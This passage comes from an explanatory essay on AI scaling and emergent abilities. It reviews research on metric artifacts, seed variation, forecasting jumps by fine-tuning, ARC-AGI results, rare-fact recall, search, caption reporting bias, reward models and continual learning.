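| 3 | 87% | 25% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% |

Performance on the whole task looks flat over two tenfold increases, then rises 57 points over the next two. In log-odds, however, it improves fastest during the flat stretch, by 7.0 and then 4.4, compared with 2.4 and 1.5 during the apparent jump. An ordinary test is far too short to detect that early progress, since the first two models would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions.

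Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share would be less striking if most of the tasks use those rules anyway. Finally, they produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

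Smoother scoring can also mislead, because it gives partial credit to useless answers. If the right answer is 1,234 and the model writes 8,234, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is no use to anyone who needs the sum. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability that looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another should count as emergent at all. The jump is real for someone who needs all ten steps done, but forecasters can predict it much better by tracking success on single steps.

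Some skills also stay flat at first under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain point. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the flat stretch, though a skill that starts improving at a threshold may improve slowly rather than jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer example, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without enough layers, whatever the metric.

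### Opposite trends within one average

The jump on MMLU has an explanation that doesn't depend on strict scoring. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on its 14,042 questions. They scored each answer by the squared distance between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option, and sorted the questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models did on them.

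On the hardest questions, performance fell as compute grew and later recovered. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. Invented scores for two halves of a test show how these movements can cancel out:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 38% | 44% | 40% | 62% |
| Hard half | 12% | 6% | 10% | 34% |
| Whole test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 48% |

The whole test stays at chance for three models, although both halves are changing throughout. The jump comes when both halves rise together.

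One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with fewer than about 3 × 10²² operations gave an average probability of 29% to the direction in which heat does flow and 18% to the right answer. They seem to have answered as if the "doesn't" weren't there, much as models did in the prize task about beagles, where scores also fell before recovering. Wu and Lo suggest that the dip on easy questions comes from overfitting, in which medium-sized models become too sensitive to chance patterns in their training data and larger ones find better solutions.

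The sorting may account for part of the pattern. A question counted as easy if small models favoured the right option, whatever the reason. On one of the easiest, about support for the Social Security Act in 1935, they gave 44%, 30%, 17% and 9% to options A, B, C and D. That could reflect either knowledge or a habit of preferring the first option or the largest number. A larger model that lost such a habit would do worse on questions where the habit had helped and better on those where it had hurt, even without any new knowledge.

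Wu and Lo found the opposing trends on six benchmarks with known jumps, but they don't expect every jump to follow this pattern. Still, splitting a flat benchmark by difficulty takes almost no effort. If scores on the easier and harder questions are moving in different directions, the skill is changing despite the flat overall score.

### Training runs that learn the skill and runs that don't

Scaling charts usually show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

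At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the networks grew, a larger share of runs succeeded, and the successful runs scored higher on average. Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four successive sizes, and a successful run scores 80% while a failed one scores zero. The average over many runs rises fairly evenly, from 8% to 24%, 48% and 72%. But a developer who trains one model at each size will most likely see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and will report a jump.

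The networks did need a minimum size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, and no amount of extra width helped networks with only one. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum. The runs also still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring doesn't explain the split.

Because training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and retrained each model from 80 different random starts. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training text, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above, while the 1.5-billion-parameter runs all scored around 25% or better. Guessing yields 25%, so the groups differed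 mostly in whether they had learned the modest skill of answering in the multiple-choice format. Nobody has shown that full-size models trained from scratch split in the same way.

If they do, a flat line from one company is weaker evidence of a limit than it appears. If each training run had a 60% chance of producing the skill, four in ten developers would see no progress at a model size where the skill is already possible. Comparing models from different companies is the closest affordable substitute for repeated runs. On visual questions about reach, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than GPT-6 Astra, although those models differ in much more than their seeds.

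### Many small skills, learned in order

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain how abrupt learning can coexist with a smooth overall loss. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of many small, indivisible skills, which it either has or lacks. Training teaches the most useful skills first, and usefulness follows a power law, so that the skill ranked k comes up with a frequency proportional to

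1 / k^(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the skills after n gives an excess loss proportional to n^−α, which is the usual scaling law. The model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills, and each affects the loss so little, that the total loss falls smoothly.

The researchers built an artificial task with these properties. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to say whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Total error fell along a power law as the networks grew or were trained on more data, while the error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the more common subtasks.

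The theory also roughly predicts when a rare skill should arrive. In Pythia, a series of open language models, loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083. Using that as α, a skill ten times further down the list comes up 12 times less often. If every skill needs the same number of parameters and examples, a model needs ten times as many parameters and 12 times as much text to learn the rarer skill, or about 120 times the compute. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so the rarer skill would arrive about three years later. The same reasoning would explain why only the larger networks in Huang and colleagues' experiments learned the rare tasks.

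Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text across the Pythia models. On some tokens it dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They infer that most predictions draw on several small skills. A benchmark that tests many such predictions should then improve gradually, and sharp jumps should mostly occur where a single missing skill was limiting performance. The three-year delay may also be an overestimate, because *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training.

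*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that found sudden improvements beneath a smooth average by sorting text into groups, and another in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The second result suggests that a jump may be coming when a model has recently mastered the parts of a skill but not the whole, even if its score on the whole is still flat.

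### How much warning can researchers get?

Once a skill has begun to improve, its future scores can be quite predictable. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute. The hard case is a skill on which every existing model is still guessing. For that case, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. Fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the more examples they get, the earlier it appears. The method works backwards from that:

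1. Take checkpoints of a small model, saved at different stages of pretraining, that are all near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, sometimes only a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, D, find the pretraining loss, E, at which accuracy begins to rise.
4. Fit the curve E = k × (log D)^a + C, and extend it down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

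The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will start to do the task without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues made forecasts from a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true starting point. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked. The last column converts their results into time at fivefold annual growth in compute:

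| Benchmark | Compute needed for the jump, relative to the forecast | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9× | 5 months |

By comparison, a thousandfold increase in compute would take more than four years. An error of 0.1 nats is also not tiny, since 0.15 nats separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion on the scaling curve of Meta's LLaMA 2 series. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another based on weaker checkpoints had succeeded, and Snell and colleagues attribute this to noise.

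They also made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16%. Their method predicted that LLaMA 2 models would suddenly start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large, so the forecast remains untested.

Wu and Lo tried to forecast jumps from their difficulty groups. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they had located the threshold by looking at where accuracy took off and had chosen the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had already seen, neither of which a forecaster could do before the jump.

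Lourie and colleagues classed 39% of their tasks as predictable from pretraining loss, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way if those tasks are typical. That figure measures how well a simple curve fits existing results, so real forecasts could succeed less often. The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Better performance measures help, but *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from later studies that they don't remove the irregularities.

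Fine-tuning therefore seems the most useful early test, but it needs examples with reliable answers, which are scarce for taste and research judgement. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A jump may be close if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples improves a flat skill. Even without that improvement, a jump could still come from a change that fine-tuning doesn't reproduce.

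### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are one such case. In the first two versions, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. People find the puzzles manageable, but language models made almost no progress on them for years.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
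|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76% (88% with more inference compute) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81% |

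A straight line through the first two scores would have reached 76% in about 2080. The actual score reached it within the year, mainly because the method changed. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to reason at length before answering, and had included some of the public practice puzzles in its training. Reasoning at length also takes more inference compute, but compute alone had a much smaller effect. Using about 170 times as much raised the o3 preview's score by only 12 points.

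Larger models don't seem to explain the rise on ARC-AGI-2 either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest systems run offline, and credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while solving a puzzle. One model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard. GPT-3, with about 2,300 times as many parameters, had scored zero on the easier first version of the benchmark.

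On ARC-AGI-3, researchers have separated the model from the method. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in July in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning between moves and compressed its history when it grew too long. The model was the same, but it scored three times as high. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then compared a similar setup with the standard one, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write:

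| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving the model's reasoning at medium effort raised the log-odds of its score by 4.6, while going from medium to maximum effort in the standard setup raised them by 1.0. The increase in effort also lowered the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. The difference between setups was still large in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved.

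The two most striking flat stretches ended for different reasons. More compute was enough to improve performance on Word in Context. On ARC-AGI-1, years of larger models brought very little improvement, as the lasting view would predict. A new method then raised scores within months, the kind of gain the transient view expects from continued development. Nothing in either flat stretch indicated whether more compute would be enough or a new method would be needed.

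The ARC Prize team plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Models will probably do badly on it at first because the designers are choosing tasks that are hard for current models, so low early scores won't be evidence of a lasting weakness.

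## Why do some skills barely respond to scale, and what has moved them?

To predict whether a skill that barely improves with scale needs more compute or a new method, we need to know why it barely improves. The skill may be rare in the training data, or it may depend on information that people don't write down. Developers may have no automatic way to reward it, or the system may lack a part that the skill needs. In each case, adding compute has had a very different effect from making a targeted change.

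### Skills that come up too rarely

Michaud and colleagues theorize that models learn rare skills late, and Huang and colleagues offer a reason. Huang and colleagues' experiment with language models used two artificial tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. In one, the model compares two of 100 random tokens that have a hidden order. In the other, the model adds numbers represented by tokens, starting again from zero after the highest number, as on a clock. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 pairs in each task out of training, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing. They varied the tasks' frequency from about a thousand examples per batch (the text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters) to one example every ten batches.

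Huang and colleagues attribute the larger models' success with rare tasks to reduced interference. A rare example nudges the parameters towards the task, but ordinary text in the batches that follow nudges the same parameters elsewhere. In a small model, this erases the progress before the next rare example arrives. A large model has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well, so ordinary text causes smaller adjustments and leaves most of the rare task's progress intact.

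Two measurements support this account. Adding one example to every batch worked better than adding 100 examples every 100 batches, although the total was the same, as one would expect if models forget during the gaps. Huang and colleagues also measured how much the adjustments from ordinary text overlapped with those the comparison task needed, where zero means no overlap. The overlap varied widely in the 20-million-parameter model but averaged 0.10, while in the 1-billion-parameter model the average was almost exactly zero.

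More compute therefore helps with a rare skill if developers use it to train a larger model. Training for longer may not help, since small networks in a simplified version of the experiment didn't improve even with ten times as many steps. Developers can instead target the skill by showing the model more examples of it, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than enlarging the model. But they can't do this for every skill, because raising a thousand skills from one example in a million to one in a thousand would fill the entire training set.

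### Rare facts

Facts are a harder case than skills, because a model can't work out a person's birthplace from a general rule. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest model in the open BLOOM series, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% right when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers deleted them for some questions and trained another model from scratch. Its accuracy was much lower on questions that had previously had many documents.

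Larger BLOOM models knew more rare facts, and the trend was very regular. It was also so shallow that matching people would take over 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. If the training text grew in proportion, that would be about 13 or 14 tenfold increases in compute, or 19 years at fivefold annual growth. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ parameters instead, which would take about 11 years. Extrapolating this far beyond the data is clearly imprecise.)

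Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured the slope again with 93 open-weight models and 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li sorted the questions by finding the first model in a ladder of six that could answer them:

| Tier | First reference model to know the answer | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
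| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The slope is small for the lowest and highest tiers because most models already know the facts in tier 1, and nearly all open-weight models are too small to know those in tiers 6 and 7. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same shape in models' recall of scholarly references, with a floor, a steep middle and a ceiling. Where each of these falls depends on the model's size and how often the topic comes up.

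A shallow slope on rare facts may therefore get steeper as models grow. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% on tier 6 without reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. If scores rose by only 7.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, GPT-5.5 would need about four million times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro to score that high, so either the slope gets steeper or something else about GPT-5.5 helped. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used a different set of obscure questions and found that the three strongest models failed to recall any correct answer only 2% to 3% of the time.

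Better training methods don't seem to help models store more facts. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which Li couldn't distinguish from zero. If the number of parameters needed for facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for reasoning, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Longer reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average but did nothing for the rarest facts. A mixture of experts is one way to add room for facts with less computation, because knowledge depended more on a model's total parameters than on the number it uses for each token.

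### What search changed

Letting models look facts up removes most of their disadvantage on rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the disadvantage disappeared. Even a simple keyword search that supplied three paragraphs improved accuracy at every level of rarity, most of all on the rarest facts.

Search also covers events that happened after training, which no amount of training compute could have taught the model. On questions of that kind, *Look It Up* (2025) found that every model scored zero without search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) shows how much the quality of the search matters:

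| GPT-5.4's setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 48.6% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% |
| Tavily search | 41.0% |
| DDG search | 36.1% |

OpenAI's search tool raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.91. A skill with a slope of 0.5 would need about 65 times as much compute to improve that much. With the other two tools, the model did worse than it did without search.

Models also have to read what they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on checking claims by 27 to 42 points. But when open-weight models answered sports questions from the short previews in the search results, 20% of their answers were out of date, compared with 2% when they cited a page they had opened (only 48 answers). With search, models can answer some questions by finding and reading evidence instead of recalling facts, and they can get better at this without storing more facts.

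### What people leave out of captions

Some information is rare because people have no reason to write it down. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias and argue that it holds back models that learn from images and their captions. They studied four skills:

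- Spatial relations, such as whether a cup is on or under a table.
- Counting objects.
- Negation, meaning which attribute an object doesn't have.
- Time, meaning whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.

In LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, only an estimated 0.1% of captions convey a spatial relation visible in the picture. The figure is also 0.1% for negation, 0.2% for time and 1.7% for counting. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of captions.

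Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, across a range of model sizes and amounts of data. Performance on spatial relations and time didn't improve with compute. Negation improved very slightly, and counting improved slowly. The table compares two of these models with later systems that generate text:

| | Spatial | Negation | Counting | Time |
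|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 11% | 50% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The negation scores are below chance because OpenCLIP models tend to ignore the word "not". Adding captions translated from other languages to the training data didn't solve the problem. It raised the negation score by four points but lowered the other three scores, so speakers of other languages seem to leave much the same things out of their captions.

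The targeted change is to ask people for the missing information. Kamath and colleagues paid annotators to describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With instructions from COCO, an older caption dataset, only 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% a relation in time. When the researchers asked for all four kinds of missing information, these figures rose to 52% and 44%.

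The researchers couldn't afford to train a large model on such captions, so they ran a smaller experiment on counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that scored 49.8% on their counting test, on another 26,000 examples. It reached 50.7% with ordinary examples and 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting. The difference between those two scores is about 19 questions out of 507, which could be chance.

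Molmo's results are more impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of the captions. Its annotators were asked for counts and positions, and the model did well on both. Only 0.3% of its training text described relations in time, hardly more than in LAION, yet it scored 80.5% on the test of those relations. Molmo is built on a language model, which could have learned about before and after from ordinary text. The flat lines for OpenCLIP therefore show that more captions and larger models didn't fix the problem in one design, but not how much of the problem came from the captions and how much from the design.

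Model-written captions can have the same problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text and often got positions and numbers wrong, such as writing "left of" for something on the right.

### Work that is hard to reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the many attempts in a training run. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a short run on a small model with about 61,000 scored answers. A program can check that many mathematics answers within a few hours, while a person who spent five minutes on each would need about two and a half working years. If only work that a program can check gets scored this quickly, that work should improve fastest. Toner and Lee use this argument to explain why AI skills could stay uneven. How uneven they stay depends on whether the gains spread to other work.

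Developers already have a partial substitute for automatic checks in the reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers itself. Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The table also includes General-Reasoner, a model that another group had trained from the same starting point on 230,000 checkable questions:

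| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 85.4% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |

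Training on mathematics improved coding by 24 points, so gains spread easily between checkable skills. It also improved conversation, but only by 71% as much as conversation training did on Arena-Hard and 45% as much on AlpacaEval 2. General-Reasoner used 46 times as many prompts and improved conversation by almost no more.

Changing the reward and the prompts together had a much larger effect. It also changed the slope. Conversation scores kept rising as Yin and colleagues added conversation prompts, while most of the gains in mathematics and code came within the first 1,000 prompts. Oddly, the model trained only on conversation did nearly as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may partly recognize correct reasoning.

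This evidence concerns small models and a skill that people can judge quickly. An AI judge scored the conversations, and both it and the reward model may give higher scores for the same superficial qualities. Length and formatting don't fully explain the gap on Arena-Hard, which remained when the scoring discounted them (77.0% against 62.8%). No comparable collection of human choices exists for research directions.

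Other work is extending automatic rewards beyond mathematics and code. *RLPR* (2025) uses the probability that the model gives to a known correct answer as the reward, so it doesn't need a separate checking program. Because it still needs that answer, it could help with law exams sooner than with matters of taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and that subjective work still needs human feedback.

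### A system that can't store what it learns

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4 got 27 points in total and GPT-5 got 57. Reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10, but long-term memory storage stayed at 0. That ability covers learning from recent experience and remembering what was learned, such as following a user's correction in later sessions or recalling the plot of a film seen earlier.

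The line is flat because training sets a model's parameters and normal use doesn't change them. A larger model may know more at release, but it still can't add what it learns afterward to its parameters, so more training compute doesn't address the problem.

Developers can instead store the information outside the parameters, for example by keeping old conversations in the prompt or having the model write notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works on sequences of related tasks in six domains, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy, that a system can discover along the way. The benchmark's gain measure separates what a system learned during the test from what it could already do.

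The gain is no longer zero. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, keeping earlier tasks in the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average gain of 0.241 and GPT-5.4 a gain of 0.189, better than dedicated memory systems. However, Asawa and colleagues found that agents often read too much into what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned.

Some tests can overstate the progress. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many memory benchmarks test whether a system can answer questions about a history it has been given. This measures access to stored text and usually can't show that the system learned anything new. A more demanding test from Epoch AI has agents play the first five days of a game's campaign ten times. When the record of play gets too long, the software compresses it, and the agents can keep specific information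 only by writing their own notes. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable models benefited significantly from a longer uncompressed record. Better memory may therefore help little until a model is capable enough to use it, in which case progress would need both scale and better memory.

The alternative is to change the parameters after release, but training on new facts tends to damage old skills, much as ordinary text erased rare tasks in Huang and colleagues' small models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only those most relevant to the new text. The model learned new facts and forgot less than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memory to models that had already finished pretraining. They adapted quickly with minimal forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning taught them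 little and made them much worse at school mathematics.

Both studies mainly tested factual questions, but learning a job involves far more than learning facts. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static and proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new facts without losing old ones.

### Scale alone and development as a whole

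A skill can therefore be lasting under scale alone and transient under development as a whole. Adding a term to the earlier formula makes this explicit:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + repairs

The lasting view assumes present methods, so it concerns only the slope b without new repairs, while the transient view includes all the terms. Long-term memory storage could have a b of zero and still reach the human bar after a change in how systems store information. Repairs can also change b itself, as the reward model did for conversation.

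A critic could object that this makes the transient view nearly impossible to refute. Whenever a skill stays flat, defenders of the view can say that nobody has found the right repair yet. They can also cite search and reasoning models as proof that repairs are eventually found, while overlooking the attempts that failed.

The reply is that each diagnosis can be tested. If reporting bias holds back negation, then replacing ordinary captions with ones that mention what is absent should raise the score without a larger model or more compute. If a large experiment of that kind failed, the transient view would lose its proposed repair for negation. The view as a whole is testable only if its defenders name the expected repairs, the resources required and a deadline, as well as the weak skills, and otherwise the objection succeeds.

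The view that these weaknesses will last has the same problem in reverse, because its defenders can call every successful repair a new method. Training models to reason at length was new in 2024 and is standard now, so any claim about "present methods" also needs a date.

Repairs also matter for parity because scale improves many skills at once, while a repair may improve only one. Kamath and colleagues found that captions written under instructions to include counts and positions had more of both, but no more relations in time. If most repairs are that narrow, fixable skills could stay weak for a long time when no developer has a commercial reason to fix them. If more repairs improve other skills too, as mathematics training did for code, developers would need far fewer repairs.
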